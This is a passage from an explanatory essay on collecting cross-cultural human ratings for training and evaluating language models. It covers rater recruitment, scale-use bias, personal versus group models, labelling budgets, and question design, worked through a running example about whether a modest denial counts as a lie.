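A company can also collect better data about particular cultures and keep the usual training method. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers rated most of the some 31,700 replies from 1 to 10 for how well they met native speakers' expectations. The researchers then paired the best and worst replies to each question and used DPO to train four small open models.

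An AI judge scored the trained models' replies by comparing them with human answers. On questions about Chinese culture, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10, but Mistral 7B improved only from 3.5 to 3.6. On questions about Arab culture, Gemma 2 9B improved from 5.3 to 5.8. The new data usually helped more than general preference datasets 3 to 17 times larger, and even a quarter of the Chinese data produced some improvement.

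A modest number of relevant labels can thus make a noticeable difference, as long as the model already knows something about the culture. But many of the questions test knowledge, for example of proverbs or local foods, and a better answer about a proverb does not show that a model has adopted a different boundary for "lie". Two Chinese raters also can't represent the several boundaries people in China may have. Guo and colleagues had a few more native speakers rate a sample of the replies, and the new ratings correlated with the original ones at about .9. This suggests the first raters' judgements were not idiosyncratic, though the second group was also small.

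### When scale use looks like a difference in values

The methods that learn from choices are fairly safe from this mistake, because a comparison doesn't change when someone scores every reply higher or lower by the same amount. Distributional preference learning never uses ratings. Oh and colleagues converted each person's scores into choices between replies, and Guo and colleagues used only the best and worst reply to each question. Random answers are a greater danger to SCPO, because someone with no real preference who scores one reply 60 and another 55 still appears to prefer the first.

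Consensus models are more vulnerable to response bias. In the yes-or-no version, people who say yes whenever they are unsure will agree with each other more often, so the model will overestimate their knowledge. Romney and colleagues recommend checking the result with covariance, a different measure of agreement that this habit does not affect.

The model with several keys corrects for each rater's habits, but it assumes that those habits average out within each group. If everyone in one group rates everything a point higher than everyone in another, the extra point becomes part of the group's key and looks like a difference in belief. The correlations between raters offer some protection, because they depend on whether ratings rise and fall together, not on how high they are. In this example, an analyst who checks the correlations should see one pattern and choose one key.

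Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, may have run into this problem. They fitted a consensus model to 2,105 American adults' answers to 62 questions about AI and found four "cultures". One was consistently more positive than the others, and another consistently more negative. These two groups may be optimists and pessimists, or they may just prefer different ends of the scale. A reversal, like the one for spitting and killing, would be better evidence of a different key.

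Methods that learn only from overall choices also cannot distinguish a different category boundary from a different weight, since either could lead a country's reward model to favour the modest denial.

### Group models or personal models?

A country model can easily stereotype its users. In the earlier example, where 70% of a country's people hold one version of "harmful" and 30% hold another, a model trained on the majority's version would be wrong for the other 30%. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide minorities within a country and encourage the idea that everyone in it is alike.

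Someone also has to decide which model each user gets. A Chilean student in Canada who writes in English to a Japanese colleague could plausibly get the model for Chile, Canada or Japan. Letting users choose would avoid the guesswork, but they would need to know how the models differ.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for adapting to individuals instead. A developer can train a small add-on for each user or put a description of the user's preferences into the prompt. According to the paper, existing software can run thousands of these add-ons on a single graphics processor, so the cost may be manageable. It also cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks. But learning what a user considers a lie rather than good manners is much harder than writing in a way that suits them, because borderline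 cases may seldom come up.

The paper discusses the risks of personal models, including manipulation, loss of privacy and people becoming stuck in their current values. Someone who counts almost nothing as a lie might get a model that always agrees with them, even when a second opinion would be most useful. Colleagues who read a misleading message also have no influence over the sender's model.

The paper proposes "bounded personalization", in which models could adapt freely to a user's preferences about style, tone and length, but only with safeguards on topics that involve values. Factual accuracy and protection against harm to other people would be the same for everyone. This division is sensible and leaves room for a single standard on serious harms, but it depends on disputed categories. Whether a modest denial is a matter of tone or of factual accuracy depends partly on whether you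 think it is a lie, so somebody still has to draw that boundary for everyone. The paper proposes drawing it through open deliberation, with a way for people to contest the result.

For choices that mainly affect the user, personal models seem preferable, because individuals differ more than countries do. A model could still use group data to make a first guess about a new user, then revise that guess as it learned more. The paper also suggests that a system should ask when it is unsure what a user prefers. If someone wants help answering a question about who paid for a present, the model could simply offer both an honest reply and a modest one.

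## Choosing raters

No training method can preserve a category boundary that none of the raters apply. Recruiting in more countries may not add boundaries, because a company can still select raters who judge alike.

### Who has done the rating

To hire raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank replies, and aimed for people who agreed with its own researchers at least 75% of the time. For legal reasons it could not hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The contractors it hired came from several countries, including the Philippines, Bangladesh and the United States. But all of them had been screened for agreement with the researchers, so their mix of nationalities is weak evidence that they drew category boundaries differently.

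Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited more deliberately. Their 1,500 participants came from the online platform Prolific and were born in 75 countries. The researchers matched two samples of around 300 people each to the British and American censuses. In other countries they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each world region similar numbers. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

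The choice of participants affected which of PRISM's 21 chatbots ranked highest. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Chance may explain part of this, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. People in different regions also had different conversations, which may explain some of the variation.

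Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were American men, their choice tended to suit the American population less well than a representative group's choice did. When all 100 were White, their choice seemed to suit the population slightly better on average but suited non-White people worse, which a company that checked only the average would have missed.

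HelpSteer3-Preference has the widest geographical spread of the three. Wang, Zeng and colleagues count 77 countries and regions, though their list seems to include Britain and Greece twice, under different codes. In their conference slides, they give a figure of more than 80. The spread looks different when the dataset is divided into its four parts.

| Part of the dataset | Countries with the most raters |
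|---|---|
| General | United States 57%, Britain 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | United States 59%, Britain 17%, Canada 10% |
| Programming | United States 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Multilingual | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

Three English-speaking countries supplied 85% of the raters for the general part, the largest. Egypt supplied 15% of the raters for computer code, but almost none for everyday conversations in English. The researchers also removed potentially unsafe prompts and replies, so the raters saw few of the cases where ideas of harm would matter most.

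Less is public about the raters behind current commercial models. The entries on human preferences in Anthropic's and Google's 2026 documents describe the type of work or data, but not where the raters come from.

### Choosing groups for a reason

In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan warned against treating people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies as typical of humanity. They reviewed comparisons of perception, cooperation, moral reasoning and other topics, and found that people from WEIRD societies were often unusual. The warning applies to raters too, but a company can't use it to decide which other people to recruit.

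Cross-cultural psychologists often choose groups that a theory predicts will differ on the task. China and Canada are a sensible pair for a task about modest denials. A third group can help explain a difference if it resembles one of the first two in only some respects. Hong Kong and Lithuania both served this purpose in the research on "immoral". The researchers might have learned less from ten more countries chosen for variety.

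Theories are incomplete, though, so it makes sense to spend part of the budget on groups for which nobody has a prediction. The Inglehart-Welzel map is a reasonable guide for choosing these groups. Saakyan and colleagues prefer it to Hofstede's older cultural dimensions, which came from a survey of IBM employees and have not had comparable updates. The map's two axes account for over 70% of the differences between countries in the underlying survey answers. But those answers concern broad values, so two countries can be close on the map and still use "lie" or "bullying" differently. The map's quadrants are coarser still and can group Confucian countries with Orthodox European ones.

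### What to ask raters about themselves

Once a company has chosen its groups, it needs a way to decide who belongs to them, but each of the usual questions can misclassify some people.

| Question | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country of longest residence | Where the rater has had most time to learn local norms | Does not show at what age |
| Country of birth | Usually where the rater grew up | Misleading for people who left as small children |
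| Country of current residence | The norms around the rater now | The rater may have just arrived |
| Nationality | Legal membership of a country | Some people have several |
| Answers to a values survey | The rater's own values | Takes time and may not cover the task |
| Self-described culture | The groups the rater identifies with | Answers are hard to compare |

Saakyan and colleagues prefer to choose raters by where they were born or have lived longest, rather than where they live now, because a recent migrant may not have adopted local norms. They prefer country of birth to nationality because people with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them the most on a rating platform.

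The evidence for this ordering is thin. The researchers compared the variables using AIC, a score that weighs how well a model fits the data against its complexity. Lower scores are better. In PRISM, grouping raters by country of birth lowered the score by 7.3 and grouping them by residence lowered it by 4.2, so both were useful and birth was slightly better. In DIVE, birth lowered the score by 7.5 while nationality raised it by 7.0, the clearest result of the three. In NLPositionality, longest residence did marginally better than current residence, but both did worse than ignoring culture. None of these tests compared birth with longest residence.

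The researchers also tried replacing the cultural zones with each country's scores on the map's two axes. They report that zones predicted ratings better in most datasets, but this seems to depend on a misplaced minus sign in the results for NLPositionality. With the sign corrected, zones did better in three of the eight datasets, scores in four, and they tied in one. The scores had an advantage because the researchers tried four versions of them. Both zones and scores are based on country averages, not the individual rater's values.

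Asking raters about their own values would avoid that problem, and raters' concern about care helped predict their ratings in D3CODE. Self-described culture may also be useful, but Saakyan and colleagues could not test it because the safety datasets they examined don't record it.

A company could easily ask migrants how old they were when they arrived. Someone who moved from Korea to Canada at three and someone who moved at thirty have the same countries of birth and residence, but they probably learned the word "lie" in different places. The language of the task can also affect bilingual people's answers, as it did when people from mainland China and Taiwan grouped objects. A company could measure this by giving bilingual raters the same items in a randomly chosen language. It could also record the region where people grew up, since answers to the grouping task varied within China too.

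Online raters may also differ from other people in their countries. About three-quarters of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey were under 35, and only 7% of the PRISM participants in Saakyan and colleagues' analysis were 55 or older. Age had a larger effect than country on how people judged polite lies, so a young pool could miss an important difference within each country. Raters who speak English and work for foreign companies may also have adopted some of those companies' norms, which would make countries look more alike than they are. Recruiting a small comparison sample offline, in the local language, would show whether this is a serious problem.

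### Why groups should judge the same items

If raters in Japan and Brazil score different replies and the Japanese raters give higher harm scores, they may be stricter, or the replies they saw may have been more harmful. A crossed design, in which both groups score the same replies, rules out the second explanation. HelpSteer3-Preference doesn't use one, so it can't show whether Chinese and American raters judge differently.

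A crossed design doesn't require every person to judge every item. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe how they recruited 23 to 25 raters for each of DIVE's 30 groups, which were defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person judged about 50 of the 1,000 images, so each group covered nearly all of them. This let the researchers compare the groups without asking anyone to look at all 1,000 disturbing images.

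### How to spend a fixed number of labels

The DIVE raters received $22.50 each, or about 45 cents per label. At that rate, $2,700 buys 50 labels from each of 120 raters, or 6,000 in total. The company can use them to cover more items, have more raters per item or include more groups.

How much each choice gains depends on how raters vary. In D3CODE, which used a scale from 0 to 4, people's general tendencies to rate high or low had a variance of about 0.41 within a cultural zone. The variation that neither the rater's general tendency nor the item explained had a variance of about 1.04. When two groups judge the same items, the 95% margins of error for the difference between them are roughly:

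- for one item: 1.96 × √(2 × (0.41 + 1.04) / K), where K is the number of raters per group on that item
- for the average over all the items: 1.96 × √(2 × (0.41 / R + 1.04 / L)), where R is the number of different raters in each group and L is the number of labels they give in total

| Groups | Raters per group on each item | Items | Margin for one item | Margin for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
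| 2 | 3 | 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±0.23 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | ±0.6 | ±0.23 |
| 4 | 3 | 500 | ±1.9 | ±0.33 |
| 4 | 15 | 100 | ±0.9 | ±0.33 |

With three raters per group, two groups would have to differ by nearly two points on a four-point range for the difference to be detectable on a single item. With thirty raters per group, a difference of 0.6 could be detected, but the company could afford only 100 items. Adding two more groups makes every comparison less precise, but it could reveal category boundaries that the first two groups don't have.

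The margin of error for the average depends almost entirely on the number of raters, because one person's strictness affects all of their labels. If 600 raters gave 10 labels each, instead of 120 giving 50 each, the margin for two groups would fall from ±0.23 to ±0.11 with the same total number of labels.

Researchers can underestimate how many labels they need if they ignore which labels came from the same rater. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to simulate a comparison between two AI models. They scrambled some of one model's answers to make it worse, then checked how many labels it took to detect the worse model reliably. On a set of toxicity ratings, 500 labels seemed to be enough for several measures, but the number rose to 2,500 when the simulation took into account that the same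 people had rated whole batches of comments. Researchers can make this correction only if the dataset includes an anonymous identifier for each rater.

The best balance between items and raters depended on what the researchers measured. On D3CODE, most measures that used the full spread of ratings needed only 1,000 labels, with 60 to 100 raters on each item. Measures based on the majority's answer needed 2,500 to 25,000 labels, and two of the four worked best with one rater per item. An earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible on a fixed budget.

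These results don't show that ten items with 100 raters each make a good dataset. Pandita and colleagues scrambled answers across all the items, so even a few items could expose the worse model. A real model might go wrong only on modest denials, and ten items might not include one. The simulation also had about 30 real ratings per D3CODE comment, so it reused some of them to simulate 100 raters.

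Training data needs to cover a wider range of prompts, because a reward model has to score replies to all kinds of prompts. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed budget for emotion labels to predict a panel's answers across many items. At all 15 budget levels, spreading the labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that also supports spreading labels when the budget is large, under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

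A company that wants both to train a model and to learn where groups of raters differ could split its budget. A few raters from each group could label a wide range of prompts for training, and many more could judge a smaller set of borderline cases to show the differences. However, it is hard to know which cases are borderline before anyone has rated them.

### Can language models stand in for missing raters?

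Language models could help by giving the labels that a missing group would have given, or by picking out items for that group to judge. Saakyan and colleagues tested both approaches.

For the first test, the researchers had four models predict whether most raters in each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe, using 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE. They trained two of the models on part of the data and gave the other two only instructions. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the unsafe items and raises few false alarms. The models beat a rule of always answering "unsafe" on two of the datasets. On D3CODE, the only dataset with ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not beat the rule consistently, and they did no better than it for the two quadrants with the fewest raters in existing datasets.

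The models may be somewhat better than these scores suggest, because the correct answers were uncertain, and some came from only three raters. If 60% of a quadrant would call an item unsafe, a panel of three will have a "safe" majority 35% of the time, and a model that correctly predicted the quadrant's majority view would then be marked wrong. All four models were also fairly small. But until a model has passed a better test, companies have no good reason to treat its answers as those of people they haven't asked.

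In a second, more encouraging test, Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to distinguish 485 culturally sensitive D3CODE comments, which only one quadrant would call unsafe, from 485 that all quadrants considered safe. The better model achieved an F1 of 0.72, a modest result given that flagging every comment would have scored about 0.67. It could still save money by selecting which items go to the diverse panel. Suppose 110 of 1,000 new items are sensitive, and the model catches 72% of them while wrongly flagging 28% of the rest. It would send about 330 items to the panel, including 79 of the 110 sensitive ones. A random selection of 330 would include only about 36.

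Such a filter has to learn from items that diverse raters have already judged, so it can't replace the first round of recruitment. An ordinary safety classifier can't replace it either, because models trained to separate safe comments from ones everyone considered unsafe did not transfer well to the sensitive comments.

A third possibility is to give a model a description of each missing rater. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested when such profiles help in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), using D3CODE and two other datasets. For models working from instructions alone, profiles made almost no difference to predictions about individuals, and accuracy, averaged over the two possible answers, stayed at about 59%. Predictions about whole populations improved much more, as the squared error in the estimated share of people who would find a text offensive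 fell from 0.19 to 0.13.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to individual quirks cancelling out in an average. No single characteristic, such as gender or region, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. But profiles also seem to have helped by making the models predict near-unanimous agreement less often. Without profiles, the models predicted for 37% of the texts that fewer than 10% of people would be offended. With profiles, that share fell to about 26%, closer to the true figure of 17%. This improvement doesn't require knowledge of any particular culture.

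A harder test is whether a model can predict when a group will react to a specific text more or less strongly than it usually does. A model would need this ability to reproduce a different category boundary. Models that reasoned explicitly about the profile beat chance on this test by less than four percentage points.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a way to decide whether a model is good enough to replace human raters, but warns that a bias shared by the raters and the model limits every test of this kind. If all the available raters count modest denials as lies and the model does too, the model will pass, even if people who never took part would disagree.

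### Do country quotas stereotype people?

Recruiting a set number of people from each country can wrongly suggest that a culture is fixed, ends at a border and is the same for everyone inside it. One country can contain several versions of a concept, but a quota can lead researchers to treat the answers of three Egyptians as representative of Egypt. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that dividing people into zones or quadrants is reductive, and that the Inglehart-Welzel map may reflect essentialism and stigmatise developing countries.

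One defense of country quotas is that countries are a necessary practical starting point. This is convincing as an argument about recruitment, because a company without quotas gets whoever is available on the platform, and on Prolific that mostly means Europeans and North Americans. Even a crude quota makes it possible to discover a disagreement that nobody in the usual pool would have raised.

A quota doesn't require each rater to speak for a country. González Barman and colleagues argue that a group of people who each have a definite point of view can give balanced feedback together, so no individual has to be balanced. This works only if the training method keeps their views distinguishable.

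The reply is a much weaker defence of using country to predict what someone thinks. A company can recruit by country and still use the answers to identify which raters draw a category boundary in the same place, as consensus models with several answer keys do. If these groups follow age or region more closely than nationality, the company can change the quotas for the next round.

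## Designing the questions raters answer

A company with raters from several countries can ask for their own views or have them apply a written standard. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that it should choose between the two openly. Mixing them produces data that neither records what people think nor teaches a model one consistent rule. The usual request for a "helpful, honest and harmless" reply mixes the two, because it names a standard but leaves raters to decide what the words cover.

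### Own views or a written standard

Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in three groups of 20 with different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. Most answers fell on the same side, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the group that gave personal views. The short definition did no better than asking for a personal view.

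The detailed guidelines raised agreement by setting one boundary for everybody. They probably changed few opinions about the posts, since raters were no longer asked for them. This approach is right when an organisation has a rule to enforce, such as a ban on helping people override a reactor's safety systems. Outsiders can read the rule and object to it, and disagreement between raters means that somebody made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. But somebody has to decide whose boundary to write down, and the guidelines can become very long. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021.

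Asking raters for their personal views is better for finding out where category boundaries differ. But it takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population, and a mistake is hard to tell from an unusual opinion.

A company can also do both in turn. It could collect personal views on modest denials, use them to choose a rule, and then have raters apply it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they used for each item. If two raters disagreed, the company could see whether they had used different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently.

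### Harms the instructions leave out

A fixed list of harms can hide what concerns raters. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from 637 people who had judged AI-generated images, apparently for the DIVE dataset. The task asked whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, but many comments were about something else. Fear was the most common emotion, mentioned 233 times, sometimes about images the rater had marked as not harmful. Some raters found distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions did not mention image quality. Others objected to the prompt, despite instructions to concentrate on the image.

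These counts show that the three categories left out some of the raters' concerns, but they don't show how widespread each concern was, because raters commented on only about 17% of the images they saw and a third of the raters never commented.

The raters also scored each image from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it. The averages for five ethnic groups ranged from 0.70 to 1.09 when raters answered for themselves, but only from 1.04 to 1.24 when they answered for others. Asking only about others would therefore have shown about half the difference between groups. Nobody told the raters who these others were, so each group may have imagined different people. A question about harm should specify who might be harmed, such as the user or the person who receives the message.

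### Concrete features and the summary word

A rating task could measure the boundary of "lie" much as Buchtel and colleagues measured that of "immoral":

1. List a few features that might matter, such as whether the listener will believe something false and whether that could hurt anyone.
2. Ask about each feature separately.
3. Ask whether the word applies, with a middle answer such as "untrue, but not a lie".
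4. Compare raters who gave the same answers about the features. If they still disagree about the word, they probably draw its boundary in different places.

The order of the questions can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. Asking about features first makes everyone consider the same facts before using the category word, but it also suggests which facts should count. Buchtel and colleagues asked about the word first, which avoids that suggestion but may lead people to adjust their later ratings to fit their first answer. A company could give each order to half of the raters in every country and measure how much the answers differ.

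Concrete questions can still have too many possible answers. In the hate-speech collection that Sachdeva and Boudol analysed, raters answered questions about insults, humiliation, dehumanisation, violence and hate speech itself. To improve the scale, Sachdeva and Boudol merged answers until five of the ten questions had only two. Two or three options may be enough for many features. The features also need checking across languages, since people may disagree about a word like "uncivilised" too.

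### Checking a translation by its cases

Researchers often check a translated questionnaire by back-translation. One translator puts it into the new language, another translates it back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a word and its standard translation apply to the same cases. Buchtel and colleagues used back-translation, yet "immoral" and *bu daode* still covered different acts.

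The cartoon studies of bullying suggest a better check:

1. Write 20 to 30 short cases, including clear examples, clear non-examples and plenty of borderline ones.
2. Describe a typical example to native speakers and ask what they would call it. This can turn up common words that dictionaries miss.
3. Ask other native speakers whether each candidate word applies to each case, and ask speakers of the original language the same about the original word.
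4. Choose the word with the most similar pattern of answers. If none is close, replace the word with a description or a list of cases that count and cases that don't.

With 100 people per language, a difference of about 14 percentage points on one case is large enough to detect. The gap between Beijing and Western students over spitting was 59 points, so even a small pilot would have found it. Across 25 cases, though, one or two differences of 14 points could easily arise by chance.

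A mismatch between raters' answers in two languages may come from how a word was translated or from a difference in how the raters judge. Giving bilingual raters the cases in both languages can help separate these causes, although bilinguals may not judge as other speakers do. A company that wants everyone to apply one standard should remove the mismatch, but a company that wants to know people's own views may be trying to measure it.

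### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short invented cases that everyone rates on the same scale as the real question. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) used them in a survey that asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office and nothing similar had happened in China.

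Respondents also rated five invented people. One of them, Moses, has no clean drinking water, cannot vote and believes that nobody in the government cares. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses. When the researchers recoded everyone's answers relative to their ratings of the invented people, the order of the two countries reversed.

Raters can use the same method for replies. Suppose Alex, Kim and Robin rate how misleading the modest denial is, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). They also rate three messages from people selling a crashed car:

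- *Mild:* the seller reports the crash but rounds down the repair bill.
- *Medium:* asked about accidents, the seller replies only that the car runs beautifully.
- *Severe:* the seller swears that the car has never been in an accident.

The recoded score shows where each rater places the denial among these messages. It is 1 if the denial is below the mild message, 2 if it is level with it, 3 if it is between mild and medium, 4 if it is level with medium, 5 if it is between medium and severe, 6 if it is level with severe, and 7 if it is above severe.

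| Rater | Mild | Medium | Severe | Modest denial | Recoded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kim | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Robin | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Alex and Kim gave the denial different scores but ranked it in the same place, so they differ only in how they use the scale. Kim and Robin both gave it a 3, but Kim considers it more misleading than the evasive seller's answer and Robin considers it less misleading.

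The method assumes that each rater uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes and the real item, and that all raters see the same amount of the quality in each vignette. The first assumption may be easier to satisfy here than in a survey, because raters judge messages in both cases, not themselves. The second would fail if Kim gave the evasive seller a 2 because Kim thinks evasive answers mislead people less. The recoding would then treat a difference in judgement as a habit of scale use. Clear cases are therefore the safest vignettes, but they mark only the ends of the scale, and the disputed replies tend to be in the middle.

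Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, tested both assumptions with people aged 50 and over in Africa and Asia, using questions about mobility and memory. Neither assumption held across countries, and the researchers concluded that they could not use the vignettes to correct comparisons between countries. The test of whether people understood the vignettes the same way covered eight countries and about 9,000 people per topic, a sample large enough to detect violations too small to matter much. But people probably disagree more about what is misleading than about what counts as difficulty walking, so vignettes about lies need at least as much checking.

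Raters may also give two vignettes the same score or put them in an unexpected order, as *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* explains. If Kim had given the mild message, the medium message and the denial a 3 each, the recoded score could be anything from 2 to 4.

Written vignettes also take time to read, so Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures instead in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*. Reading time matters less in a rating task, because the same vignettes can serve a whole session. Three vignettes add only 6% to a batch of 50 replies, though a question about a different quality needs its own set.

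### Repeats, open choices and reasons

Asking raters to repeat some items shows how much disagreement to expect even when groups don't differ. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. If that figure is typical, two people with identical tastes would also agree only about 68% of the time. The researchers found "slightly better" choices so unreliable that they tested models only on "much better" ones. That removes noise, but it may also remove borderline cases where category boundaries differ. Repeating every item would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small set can be useful.

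Letting raters accept several replies or none, as Chua and colleagues did, means that an acceptable reply doesn't look rejected just because the rater had to choose another. Someone who finds both the modest denial and the admission acceptable can say so. But lenient raters accept more replies, and the answers don't rank the acceptable ones. Asking raters to pick the best reply as well solves the ranking problem but requires one more answer.

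*Asking for a reason* can reveal a misreading or a consideration that the questions left out. If comments are optional, a talkative minority will write most of them, as happened with the images. Requiring a reason on a random selection of items works better. People may still give reasons they thought of only after choosing, and somebody has to read and sort them.

*Testing items for group differences* shows where to look more closely. Researchers can match raters on cases that seem clear everywhere, then check whether matched raters from different groups still answer a borderline item differently. For survey questions, Padgett suggests flagging a country if its position shifts the probability of an answer by about ten percentage points and the difference is statistically reliable. The ten-point threshold is a rule of thumb, but some minimum is sensible in a large dataset.

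### Replies that contain the difference

Raters can't express a difference that the replies don't contain. For example, if every reply admits that the user paid for the present, raters who would accept a modest denial can't show it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that this problem is common. The researchers showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several replies to everyday prompts, with the replies selected to express different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 AI models. In English, the models' replies leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Sampling more replies from the same model didn't help much. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included at least one with traditional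 values.

The problem was mostly the models' default behaviour, because they could write other replies when asked. When the researchers told a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" and had it write all four together, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

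To test how variety in the replies affects training, researchers tried to teach two models to favour particular values, using prompts from PRISM. With ordinary replies, even ones from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals little more often than chance. With replies that varied in the values they expressed, the trained models won about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that models can hardly learn a preference if the replies never differ in that respect. It does not show that the models learned real people's preferences, because an AI judge both chose the preferred replies and scored the results.

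The researchers then used varied replies to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written reason. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies. That is enough people to show disagreement about a prompt, but too few to compare the five countries on it. The raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, which makes this kind of data expensive to collect.

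Asking a model for "diverse values" also leaves the choice of differences to the model, and a model trained to be honest might never produce a denial made out of modesty. When a company already knows which boundary it wants to study, it should deliberately write replies that fall on different sides of it but are similar in length, tone and quality, so that raters don't choose between them for some other reason.

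### A redesigned task for the modest denial

In the leaving-present example, the task could begin with some background: the user paid for the whole present herself, somebody at work asks who paid, and nobody will owe her money if they find out. Reply A denies that she paid, reply B says that she did, and reply C changes the subject. Each rater then answers six questions:

> 1. Who paid for the present?
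> 2. Which replies are acceptable, and which is best?
> 3. Where you work, would people take reply A literally or as a polite way of declining thanks?
> 4. From 0 to 4, how likely is the person who asked to believe something false, and how much could that hurt anyone?
> 5. Is reply A a lie, untrue but not a lie, or neither?
> 6. Why did you choose that answer to question 5?

The overall choice comes early so that the questions about lying don't make honesty seem more important than it otherwise would. Ma and colleagues used a similar order in their research on modesty. They checked that participants remembered the story, asked who deserved more praise and why, and only then asked who had not told the truth. The memory check was worthwhile because eight of the 57 students in their first study failed it three times.

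| Source of disagreement | How the task isolates it | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | Question 1, and a few items repeated days later | One more answer per item, plus the repeats; honest misreadings also count as errors |
| Different facts | The background and question 3 | One more answer; raters may misjudge their colleagues |
| Scale use | Question 4, asked about the three car sellers as well | Six more answers per session; groups may see the sellers differently |
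| Category boundary | Question 5, among raters who agree on questions 3 and 4 | Four more answers, counting questions 3 and 4; needs many raters to find enough matches |
| Weights | Question 2, among raters who agree on questions 3 to 5 | One more answer than an ordinary choice; needs even more raters |

Suppose Alex and Kim both think that the denial will leave the person who asked believing something false, but that nobody will be hurt. If Alex calls the denial a lie and Kim calls it untrue but not a lie, they draw the boundary of "lie" in different places. If both call it a lie, but Alex prefers the admission and Kim prefers the denial, they weigh honesty and modesty differently. If Kim instead thinks that everyone at work would recognise the denial as good manners, they first disagree about whether the person who asked will believe it, which is a question of fact.

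The hardest case is still a rater who avoids the word "lie" because they approve of the denial. The reason given in question 6 may help. The company could also add a message with the same false statement but a selfish motive, such as a user who denies paying because she used money that wasn't hers. If Kim calls that a lie, the motive clearly affects how Kim uses the word, but this could be either because motive is part of what "lie" means to Kim or because Kim avoids the word for denials they approve of.

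The six questions need eight answers per item, compared with one for an ordinary choice between replies. If a company used them for 100 borderline items out of 2,000, each full set of labels would need 2,700 answers instead of 2,000, or 35% more. The vignettes and repeated items would add a few more, and written reasons take longer than ticking a box. Using all six questions for every item would take eight times as many answers as the ordinary choice, and most of the extra answers would be about replies on which raters already agree.
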